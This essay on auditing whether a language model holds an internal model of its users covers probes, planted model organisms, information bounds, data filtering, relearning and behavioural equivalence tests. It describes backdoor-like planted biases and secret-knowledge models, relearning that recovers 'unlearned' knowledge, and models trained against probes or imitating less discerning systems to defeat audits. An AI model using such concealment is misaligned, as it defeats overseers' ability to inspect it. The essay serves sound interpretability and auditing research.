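A researcher has to test the exact rule she will use to decide. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) examined whether a model's internal routing signals contain information that its outputs lack. With 10,000 examples, one of its component tests reached 80% power for gains of about 0.003 to 0.005 nats. The positive controls had gains of 0.0037 to 0.0189 nats, which were generally large enough for that test to detect. But the full rule requires two scores to agree in at least two of three training runs, and according to the study, the power of the component tests does not establish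 the power of the full rule.

### Whether planted user models resemble natural ones

The calculation assumes that the probe detects user models that arise in ordinary training as well as it detects planted ones. Suppose instead that only a fraction r of natural user models resemble the planted ones, and the probe misses all the others. Even if it never misses a planted user model, its miss rate on natural ones is 1 − r, so with 5% false positives the ratio cannot exceed 0.95/(1 − r). If r is 90%, this limit is 9.5, however many controls the auditor runs. After the probe finds 40 out of 40 planted user models, a failure to find a natural one would raise her credence that none exists from 10% to 39% if r is 90%, and to only 16% if r is 50%.

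In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms, which are networks with deliberately planted traits, and found that many were unrealistically easy to read. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's on the first five tokens of random web text. Although this text was unrelated to the training data, the average difference often revealed the topic of that data. A language model given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect.

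Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. An earlier version of their study did not mix in unrelated conversations, and methods that read activations worked unrealistically well on models with a secret word. They then added ten times as many unrelated examples as relevant ones, but they still warn that secrets arising through ordinary training may be spread more widely across a network and harder to find.

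Their study also includes models that, like some described earlier, answer as if every user had the same gender. The same training would work for almost any user attribute. But the auditor's probe is meant to detect differences between users, so she needs control models whose answers change with the user.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) provides the most direct test of whether planting affects detection. The researchers used seven training methods to train 61 small language models, each to show one of three harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food. Within each group, they matched how often the models showed the habit, in most cases to within six percentage points. They then trained further models, called students, on the first models' answers.

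The habits were equally strong in behaviour, but some were easier to detect from activations than others. The table gives the average accuracy of activation oracles, the question-answering decoders described earlier. It also shows how much a null result would count as evidence of absence if accuracy equalled power and the false-positive rate were 5%.

| How the habit was planted | Oracle accuracy | Ratio | Credence in absence, from 10% |
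|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% | 1.6 | 15% |
| As part of the model's original preference training | 10.8% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Training on another model's answers, average | 16.3% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Training on answers from a preference-trained model | 5.6% | 1.0 | 10% |

Preference training teaches a model to favour one of two possible answers. If the mathematics assistant has a user model, it probably came from this kind of training on users' ratings, so the second row is the closest comparison. An auditor who measured her power on the average directly trained model would overestimate it nearly fourfold.

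Finding an unknown habit is harder than predicting a labelled attribute, so these figures do not estimate the power of a linear probe for expertise. They do show that two models can behave alike without being equally easy to read. Szablewski and colleagues did not find a simple correction. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracles' accuracy substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also changed from one habit to another and sometimes between the two base models.

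In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to let a patient's gender, age or race affect its medical answers, for example by choosing a low dose for Asian patients. They audited 163 models that showed the planted bias and compared the audit results with how well each model had kept its original abilities.

Wang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to look for bias-related words in the models' activations. Among models with the race bias, they found more of these words in those with higher medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, they found fewer in those with better general chat quality (correlation −0.40). Damage from planting a trait may therefore make it easier or harder to find, although the researchers note that their results are only correlations.

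Their models also show why planting a behaviour is not the same as planting a user model. The case descriptions mentioned the patient's gender, which the original Llama could presumably already represent, and the training changed what the model did with that information. Similarly, if the auditor trains copies of the mathematics assistant to treat experts differently, her probe may succeed on them because the assistant already represented expertise. She should run the probe before and after this training, and count only the copies on which it failed beforehand.

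User models that arose naturally would be better controls, but most of the known examples were found by probes. They therefore underrepresent the user models that probes miss, and testing a probe on them would overstate its power. Networks whose behaviour had already shown that they respond to the user would be useful natural controls. Without these, the auditor should plant user models by several training methods, at several strengths and in forms that defeat simple probes, such as a representation of whether the user agrees with the assistant. The probe's lowest success rate across the planted models would be a safer guide than its average. If a developer trains the network against the probe, the estimate of the probe's power no longer applies.

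### An upper bound for one class of probes

An auditor can make a narrower claim without positive controls. If she has enough data and can find the best probe in a stated class, she can put an upper limit on the information in the activations that is usable by that class.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* proves such a limit for linear predictors. Let the activations have length at most k_x, code the attribute as a number of size at most k_y, and limit the length of the predictor's weights to 1. With N examples, the usable information measured in the sample differs from the true value by at most

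M / √(4N) × (1 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ))), where M = (k_x + k_y)² + ln 2π,

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If the auditor rescales the activations to a length of at most 1 and codes novices as −1 and experts as +1, the margin at 95% confidence is about 35/√N nats. With 2,000 conversations this is 0.77 nats, more than the 0.5 nats that a perfect predictor of this kind could gain. She would need 12 million conversations to reduce it to 0.01.

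This guarantee limits errors in both directions, but a claim of absence needs only the upper limit, for which a simpler argument is enough. Consider the best possible probe in the class, which the auditor doesn't know. On her training data, its average cross-entropy can't be lower than that of the probe that fits those data best. Its average on a random sample is also unlikely to be far above its true average. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

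usable information ≤ gain on the training data + c√(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

where c is the difference between the largest and smallest loss possible on one conversation. The usual roles of the data are reversed here. Fresh conversations give a lower bound on usable information, while the training data give an upper bound, because overfitting can only make the training score look too good.

Suppose the auditor has one conversation from each of 100,000 users and limits the probe's weights so that its score always lies between −3 and 3. Then c is 4.33 bits and the margin is 0.017 bits at 95% confidence. If the best-fitting probe gains 0.010 bits on the training data, no probe in the class can gain more than 0.027 bits on average from users like these.

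The limit on the weights is essential because without it, a linear probe on 5,120 activations could typically fit 2,000 conversations perfectly, and the upper bound would be a useless 1 bit. But the limit also excludes probes that amplify faint signals. Suppose the value along one direction in the rescaled activations is exactly +0.01 for every expert and −0.01 for every novice. A probe with weights of length 3 can only produce scores of ±0.03 from this, which gains 0.021 bits and is within the auditor's bound. A linear probe with larger weights would classify every user correctly with certainty.

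To rule out such a signal, she could allow scores between −300 and 300, but the largest possible loss would then be 100 times greater. She would need about a billion conversations to restore the margin of 0.017 bits. This is a serious gap because Anthropic found that small-magnitude patterns affect Claude's performance on some tasks.

### Why multilayer probes break the guarantee

The upper bound uses the lowest training loss that any probe in the class can reach. The auditor can find this loss for a linear probe because cross-entropy is a convex function of the weights, so training can't get trapped in a poor local minimum. A standard calculation shows how close training has come to the lowest loss.

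The regularised linear probes in Probe-Ably, the software that Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) present in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, keep this property. They minimise the sum of the probe's losses plus

λ‖W‖\*,

where ‖W‖\* is the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, a measure that penalises complicated probes. For a probe with a single row of weights, this is simply their length. A larger λ therefore has the same effect as a stricter limit on the weights.

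The loss of an MLP is not convex, so an MLP may finish training at a loss of 1 bit when different weights in the same network would have given 0. The auditor would then report an upper bound near zero for a class of probes that can extract everything. The MLPs in the Obliviator experiment failed in this way.

Ravichander and colleagues also found that MLPs with more units were not always more accurate. A larger MLP can represent any function that a smaller one of the same depth can, so adding units cannot lower the best achievable score. When the measured score falls, training has failed to find the best probe or has overfitted the data.

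Ferreira and colleagues recommend training probes with many settings and comparing them across a range of complexity. This makes a missed signal less likely, but a search that finds nothing still does not establish the lowest possible loss. For an MLP, the argument that works for linear probes gives the auditor no useful bound. If the MLP fits its training data perfectly, she knows that the lowest loss is essentially zero, but her upper bound is the whole bit. If it does not, she can't tell whether a better fit exists.

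She can still get a bound for some nonlinear readers by fixing the nonlinear part in advance. For example, she could give a linear probe the product of every pair of activations, about 13 million numbers for a layer with 5,120 activations. Such a probe can read the exclusive-or code, because a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab, and finding the best probe of this kind is still a convex problem. But the bound covers only the combinations she included.

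### A claim that the evidence could support

With the results supposed above, and with experienced teachers reading the same conversations, the auditor of the mathematics assistant could write:

> We studied one conversation from each of 100,000 users, half novices and half experts. Experienced teachers correctly identified the user's level in 90% of a random sample of these conversations. At the last token of layer 20, no linear probe with scores between −3 and 3 can gain more than 0.027 bits about the user's level, on average over users drawn in the same way (95% confidence).

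The claim is in bits because a limit on usable information does not limit accuracy. In the earlier exclusive-or example, a simple threshold reached 75% accuracy even though linear probes could extract no usable information. Finding the linear boundary with the highest accuracy is not a convex problem, so the auditor can't get a guarantee for accuracy in the same way.

The teachers' result shows that the messages contained much more than 0.027 bits about the user's level. Without that result, the same sentence might be true only because everybody had pasted in a textbook exercise. The condition of one conversation per user also matters. Repeated conversations with the same person are not independent, so 100,000 conversations with 1,000 people would not justify so small a margin.

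Extending the claim to more places in the network requires a fairly small increase in the margin. To cover the last token at all 40 layers with the same overall confidence, the auditor divides the allowed 5% chance of error by 40, which raises the margin from 0.017 to 0.025 bits. Covering 20,000 combinations of layer and token raises it to 0.035 bits. These bounds apply to each place separately, so they do not limit what a reader could learn by combining several tokens or layers.

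The auditor could add that her full procedure found all 40 planted user models, as long as she describes how she planted them. That result is evidence about whether the assistant has a user model at all, but its strength depends on how closely the planted models resemble natural ones. The upper bound does not depend on that resemblance, but it doesn't cover MLPs, attributes other than expertise, or different users. If the developer later offers the assistant to schoolchildren, who write differently from the people in the audit, the auditor has to collect new conversations and recalculate the bound.

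## Evidence from inputs, training data, fine-tuning and behaviour

The auditor's limit of 0.027 bits covers one attribute and one class of probes. A developer who controls the mathematics assistant's inputs can get a limit for every attribute and every possible reader without training a probe.

### Removing the user's words

Suppose a user writes, "My class did this on Monday and I'm lost. Why is the sum of two even numbers even?" A separate program, the front end, translates the request into a formal language and discards everything else. The assistant receives only a canonical form Z, in which the front end has renamed the variables in order of appearance:

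for all integers x₁ and x₂, if x₁ is even and x₂ is even, then x₁ + x₂ is even.

The user's attributes U influence the message, the front end computes Z from the message, and the network computes its activations R from Z. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(U;R) ≤ I(U;Z).

This limit is the same kind as the one set by the text of a conversation, but the developer has lowered it deliberately. It holds at every layer and for both linear and nonlinear codes.

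There is also an exact result. Two users who submit the same statement put the network in the same state, so

I(U;R|Z) = 0.

The activations can contain information about the user only through the choice of theorem. The network no longer receives evidence of the user's spelling, confusion or impatience, or of any mixture of traits that nobody has named.

The result applies only to the network behind the front end. Mahran points out that what a system can distinguish depends on where one draws its boundary, and the front end reads the user's prose. If the front end is a language model, it may have its own user model. Any program that later rewrites the formal proof for a human reader may have one too. A developer's claim that the system does not see its users' words could therefore be true of the prover but not of the whole product.

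### What the canonical form still reveals

The choice of problem may reveal a lot about a user's level. If 80% of novices' requests concern introductory results and 80% of experts' requests concern advanced ones, topic alone identifies a user's level with 80% accuracy. Z then contains at least 0.28 bits about the level that the network could use. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topic was the strongest predictor of chat models' advice in the real conversations they studied.

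A faithful translation also preserves mistakes, so if a novice leaves out a hypothesis, the front end may pass on a false statement. Sorting the hypotheses and renaming the variables removes superficial differences, but no program can reduce all logically equivalent statements to a single form, because logical equivalence is undecidable in general. If the front end is a language model, it might also produce a more explicit formulation when the request sounds uncertain, which would carry information about the user's tone into Z.

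Many chat systems add the date and hour to the input, and the time of a request can be evidence about who sent it. For example, requests that arrive late on the night before a problem set is due probably come mostly from students.

History is more serious because small leaks add up. Suppose each request points to the user's true level with a probability of only 60%, independently of the others. One request reveals 0.03 bits, but if the network receives 20 requests from the same person, a majority vote identifies the level with 81% accuracy. The limit for a single request applies only if the developer clears the network's context after each one and stores nothing about the user between requests.

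Whether the developer can measure I(U;Z) depends on how many forms Z can take. If the assistant accepts only a catalogue of 100 theorems, the developer can count how often novices and experts request each one. No predictor can beat a table of the true frequencies, so there is no risk that training has missed a better one. With 100,000 independent requests, the table's estimate is too high by about 0.0007 bits on average, and chance moves it by at most a few thousandths of a bit. But if users may submit any theorem, most statements will appear only once. The table will fit its own data almost perfectly and give an estimate close to 1 bit, which is useless as an upper limit.

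The developer can make I(U;Z) zero by having a program assign the problems without reference to the user. This would suit a system that works through a list of open conjectures, but not a tutor, whose users need to ask about the step that confuses them.

### Filtering the training data

A developer who must accept ordinary messages could try to stop the network from learning what those messages reveal about people. Work on dangerous knowledge gives some idea of how well this might work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after removing text about biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.

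The filtered models performed at about chance on a test that scored each possible answer separately, while their general abilities were unaffected. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of related text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models that had received safety training only after learning the material. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

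Filtering works less well against user models, because a user model depends on information that arrives during the conversation. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Similarly, a network trained without text about novices might not associate a misused term with inexperience, but it could still respond to a user who writes, "I'm new to this, so please define every term."

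It would also be hard to decide what to remove, because signs of expertise appear in almost everything people write about mathematics, whereas text about biological threats contains distinctive words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) treated medicine as the unwanted subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computation to predict medical text as badly as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on document-filtered data, and over 7,000 times less to predict it as badly as one trained on token-filtered data.

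A network whose learning is slowed by a factor of 7,000 still learns, and a small amount of leftover text can be enough. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter for signs of expertise would have to catch similar fragments in proofs, forum questions and textbooks, and someone would first have to label them. The filter would also miss any attribute that nobody thought of, just as an auditor would.

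Rathi and Radford filtered unwanted tokens either by replacing them or by leaving them in the text and excluding them from the training loss. The second method carries a further risk that the network, which still receives the tokens as input, will learn to represent them because they help to predict what follows. If a developer of the mathematics assistant excluded only the users' messages from the loss, training would still reward the network for using those messages to predict suitable replies.

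Later training could also restore what the filter removed. If users give higher ratings to answers that suit the reader, the assistant can learn from the ratings alone which kinds of message call for more explanation. Evidence from training data therefore has to cover every stage of training. Such evidence lowers the probability that the assistant learned to use signs of a user's level, but those signs are still present in the activations, since even an untrained transformer produces different activations for different messages.

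### Comparing how fast two networks learn

An auditor can use fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, to check whether filtering worked. She trains both the assistant and a control network to predict users' level of expertise from their conversations. The control has the same architecture and prior training as the assistant, except that it never saw the material in question. If the assistant already distinguishes novices from experts internally, it may need only a few examples to learn to report the difference, while the control would first have to learn the distinction.

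The test can find knowledge that ordinary questions miss. The clearest cases come from unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained network. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a model's score on the material it was supposed to forget fell from 78.90 to 0.00, then rose to 78.21 after relearning. Methods that did not retrain the model, such as storing its weights at lower precision, did not restore the knowledge. An auditor who had only asked questions would have wrongly concluded that the suppressed knowledge had been removed.

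Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, provide a way to measure learning in bits. They record the network's loss on each training example before the network learns from it, and subtract the loss that the finished network has on new examples:

EDL = Σ [loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples].

This resembles the code length that Voita and Titov used for probes, except that training now changes the whole network. Suppose the assistant and the control both start at a loss of 1 bit per label and finish at 0.3. If the assistant's loss falls in a straight line over the first 100 conversations, its excess description length is 35 bits. If the control's loss takes 2,000 conversations to fall in the same way, its excess description length is 700 bits. The control needed 20 times as much information from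 the labels to reach the same performance.

Part of any such figure comes from each network learning that the expected reply is "novice" or "expert". Donoway and colleagues show that learning the format produces an early drop in loss unrelated to the ability of interest. The auditor can reduce this effect by first training both networks to give these replies to questions that have nothing to do with users.

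The assistant might learn to predict users' expertise faster than the control because it is better at reading in general. A researcher can check this by training fresh copies of both networks to predict something impersonal, such as whether a problem concerns algebra or geometry. If the control needs three times as many bits as the assistant for both tasks, the assistant's lead on expertise is no evidence of a user model. If the control needs three times as many bits for expertise but the same number as the assistant for topic, the lead is specific to users.

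The form of the training text also affects speed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that models recovered supposedly forgotten material mainly when the new text had a similar sentence structure, and that a shared topic mattered less. Updating a small set of added weights restored the material faster than retraining the full network. An auditor should therefore test several phrasings and training methods, and use the same ones on both networks.

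### When the two networks learn equally fast

If the assistant and the control learn to predict expertise at the same speed, the simplest explanation is that the assistant had no head start. This is some evidence against a user model, but a network with a user model could produce the same result in several ways.

The task may be too easy. If word counts alone predict the level, as they did for the role-played users that Garg re-examined, both networks could learn the relevant words from a few dozen examples, and an existing user model would hardly reduce the training needed.

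The filter may have left enough material for the control to learn about users. Both networks would then have the same advantage, and equal learning speed would not show whether either has a user model. Alternatively, the assistant may have a user model that does not help it learn the auditor's labels. For example, representing whether a user agrees with the assistant's last claim would not help the assistant learn any faster which users are experts.

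Rare signals are also easy to miss because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, structure that matters only for rare inputs contributes little to average performance. An assistant that recognises experts with certainty in 1% of conversations could have almost the same learning curve as one that never recognises them.

Slower learning than the control isn't evidence of absence either. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had undergone unlearning with a control model retrained without the forgotten images. After a short relearning attack, the unlearned models for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, produced fewer of the forgotten images than the control did. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, every unlearned model produced more than the control. The CelebA result suggests that the models had kept information about the faces. A lack of information can't explain the MNIST result, because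 the control hadn't been trained on the forgotten digits. Unlearning had probably made the models resistant to learning those digits again, and a developer could likewise train an assistant to resist learning about its users.

The comparison is therefore more useful when its result counts against the developer. A large, specific head start is good evidence that the assistant already had relevant information. Equal speed is evidence that the assistant lacked such information only if the same procedure has detected a head start in networks with planted user models, and even then only for the labelled attribute.

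### Matched users who differ in one attribute

The developer may care less about what the assistant could learn than about how it treats people now. The auditor can test this by sending the assistant the same problem from users who differ in one respect and comparing the answers. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new answers after changing only the stored name of the user, so any systematic difference between the answers had to come from the name.

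The answers also vary by chance, and this complicates the comparison. Suppose a model suggests an education project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a random pair of answers, a woman will get education and a man engineering 25% of the time, which looks like a stereotype. The reverse will also happen 25% of the time. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

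net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs.

In this example the net rate is zero, as it should be. A language model judged the pairs without being told which answer went to which user, because when it was told, it labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype.

Across random English prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in all the models the researchers tested, but it was higher for some tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%. Another prompt asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects differed between two user names, but it became the same for both when the researchers changed "5" to "some". An auditor who tested only the second wording would have concluded that the name made no difference.

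Real effects can also cancel out in a net rate. Suppose the mathematics assistant omits more steps for novices than for experts on algebra problems, but fewer on geometry problems. The overall difference could be zero even though the assistant responds to the user's level in every answer. The auditor should therefore test each topic separately, as Eloundou and colleagues did with 66 tasks.

Expertise is harder to vary than a name. If the auditor adds "I teach this course" to one message and "I'm taking this course" to the other, she tests how the assistant responds to a direct statement of expertise, which users seldom make. If she rewrites the whole question in a novice's style, she may change the question itself. Eloundou and colleagues hold writing style and topic fixed, which keeps the comparison clean, but they acknowledge that their method therefore misses differences in both. They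 also used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer would have changed what a real user wrote next. A simulated user can continue the conversation, but its later messages may differ in more than the chosen attribute.

### Testing for equivalence

Suppose the auditor sends each of 50 problems twice, once as a novice and once as an expert, and records whether each proof contains an unjustified step. For five problems, only one of the two proofs contains such a step, the novice's in four cases and the expert's in one. This difference of six percentage points is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the assistant treats the groups alike, because 50 pairs are too few to detect even a fairly large difference.

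An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor states a margin Δ in advance, the largest difference she is prepared to ignore, and starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large. She rejects this assumption, with a 5% risk of error, if

|d| + 1.645 × SE < Δ,

where d is the observed difference and SE its standard error. Too little data now makes the test fail, so a careless auditor cannot establish equivalence by testing too few users.

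With 2,000 pairs, of which 10% differ, the standard error is about 0.7 points. If the observed difference is 0.5 points, the left-hand side is 1.7. She can claim that the true difference is below two points, but not that it is below one. Even if the observed difference were zero, she would need about 2,700 pairs to support a margin of one point.

Neplenbroek and colleagues' study of real conversations shows why the margin matters. Many of the differences in the advice that models gave to different demographic groups were significant at the 1% level. But on yes-or-no questions, the largest gap between groups was under five percentage points, and the average gap in each subject area was between 0.7 and 2.2 points. With thousands of conversations, a significance test can detect a real difference that an equivalence test would show is too small to matter.

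Averages can be equal even when a network responds strongly to individual conversations. The same answers differed by up to 50 percentage points between conversations, and a test with a margin of five points might miss this entirely.

The auditor can test several outcomes, such as the length of the proof, the number of definitions and the number of unjustified steps. If she claims equivalence only when every test succeeds, she does not need to correct for the number of tests, since the joint claim is false only if at least one true difference exceeds its margin. She still has to think of the outcomes. Eloundou and colleagues partly automated this step by having a language model suggest features that distinguish the answers to two groups, merging similar suggestions and testing each one on many pairs. Another option is to train a classifier to guess from an answer which user received it. If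 the classifier succeeds, the answers depend on the user. If it fails, they may still depend on the user in ways the classifier missed, just as activations may contain information that a probe missed.

### Uniform answers from a state that is not uniform

A successful equivalence test limits how much the assistant used the attribute in the situations the auditor tested, but not what the activations contain. Eloundou and colleagues found that the biases of finished models were about 3 to 12 times smaller than those of the same models before reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model to give preferred answers. The training could have reduced bias in the answers by removing the association with names or by stopping that association from reaching the output.

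*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) compared the two levels directly. The researchers gave 14 Llama and Qwen models the answers of 272 real people to one psychological questionnaire and had the models predict the same people's answers to six others. People's scores on such questionnaires correlate, and the researchers measured how strongly each model exaggerated or understated these correlations. A value of 1 meant that the model's correlations matched the human data.

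The figure ranged from 0.53 to 1.53 in the models' answers, but only from 1.38 to 1.77 in their activations. Some models' answers therefore understated the connections between a person's traits, while a probe of their activations found connections stronger than the human ones. Hsu and colleagues call this gap *readout attenuation* and attribute most of the differences in output to how the models read out the information they represent.

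The internal figures need some caution because the probe's own baseline was about 1.3 in a synthetic test, so the probe may account for much of the apparent exaggeration. After the researchers subtracted this baseline, the models still varied, and the adjusted figures still predicted their behaviour closely (correlation 0.88). The task was also easier than inferring a user's traits from a conversation, because the models received explicit questionnaire answers about a third person. But models with fairly similar internal structure still differed widely in their outputs, which is enough to undermine the inference that uniform answers reflect a uniform internal state.

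Mahran gives a general reason for the same caution. As with probe readings, different answers prove that a system distinguishes two inputs, but identical answers do not prove that it fails to. If the system exactly imitates a less discerning one, an auditor cannot tell the two apart by their answers, however many prompts they try. Mahran concludes that a claim of absence based on behaviour alone has to assume that the system cooperates. The problem can also arise without deliberate concealment. If a developer rewards the mathematics assistant for giving every user the same proof, training may suppress the effects of a user model while leaving that model available for other tasks.

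### The world-model theorem

If user models were necessary for some tasks, poor performance on those tasks might be a sign that the assistant lacked one. The closest result is a theorem in Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), *General agents contain world models*. It says that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment. It applies under these conditions:

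- The environment has finitely many states, and fixed probabilities determine which state follows each action.
- Every state is reachable from every other state by some sequence of actions.
- The agent observes the state fully, has at least two possible actions and does not choose at random.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

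The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent is a tutor that gives short explanations, and let P be the probability that a student accepts one. We let the agent choose between pressing A and then trying to have at most k of the next 50 explanations accepted, or pressing B and trying to have more than k accepted. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so it presses B when k is low and A when k is high. The value of k at which it switches, divided by 50, is close to P.

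An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the performance condition limits the error. If P̂ is the estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps must contain an estimate within 0.07 of the truth. For goals of 11 steps, the estimate need only be within 0.22.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's performance condition, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error.

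*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot observe the full state, provided δ is below one half. It also shows that the agent needs to handle only simpler goals, each with at most two alternatives.

### Why a world model is not yet a user model

The theorem concerns fixed facts about how the environment responds, such as the proportion of students who accept a short explanation. A network could hold such facts in its weights and apply them to everyone. The extension by Cifuentes makes the difference between holding these facts and knowing the present situation especially clear, because it applies even when every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent receives no information about its present situation, but it must still contain the probabilities.

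Treating the user's level of expertise as part of the environment's state does not help much. The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, so the assistant would have to be able to turn any novice into an expert and any expert back into a novice. Permanent attributes such as place of birth cannot meet this requirement.

The auditor can get closer by treating each user as a separate environment and starting the test after a few messages. Suppose experts accept a short explanation 70% of the time and novices 40%. If the assistant met the condition for 101-step goals with both groups, its choices would have to imply an acceptance rate within 0.07 of the truth for experts and within 0.08 for novices. These ranges do not overlap, so the assistant would have to choose differently for the two groups, which it could do only by using something in the earlier messages. This would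 establish that it had a user model, although real conversations are far from the small, unchanging environments in the theorem.

The theorem does not cover an assistant whose goals extend only to its next reply. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. A mathematics assistant trained to produce one good answer at a time may be closer to this case than to a tutor that plans a course. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes need not know about the hidden state behind the observations. This applies to a goal such as "the user clicks on the approval button", but not to "the user understands the proof", which concerns a hidden state.

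### What poor performance would imply

The theorem shows that competence implies a world model, but failure at a task does not show that the model is missing. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a world model could still perform badly because it plans poorly. They add that a probe might find the model in such a case when their own method does not.

A simple task shows what the auditor can conclude. The assistant must choose between a short and a long explanation. Experts accept the short one 90% of the time and the long one 30% of the time, and for novices the rates are reversed. If there are equal numbers of experts and novices, an assistant with no information about the user's level will succeed 60% of the time however it chooses. An assistant that always knew the user's level could reach 90%.

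If the assistant chooses the right explanation for 75% of its users, its activations must have contained at least 0.19 bits of information about their level, and a developer could not claim that it had no user model. If it chooses the right explanation for 60%, it may lack a user model, or it may have one but give everyone the same explanation because its training rewarded consistency.

The auditor can make the second possibility less likely by briefly training the assistant with rewards for choosing well, then testing it again. Long training would teach almost any capable network to recognise experts, so she has to compare the assistant with networks that she knows have or lack a user model. Suppose that after the same brief training, 36 of 40 networks with planted user models score above 70% and no network without one does. If the assistant stays at 60%, and we take these rates at face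 value, its failure to pass 70% is ten times as likely without a user model as with one, assuming the planted models resemble those that ordinary training produces.
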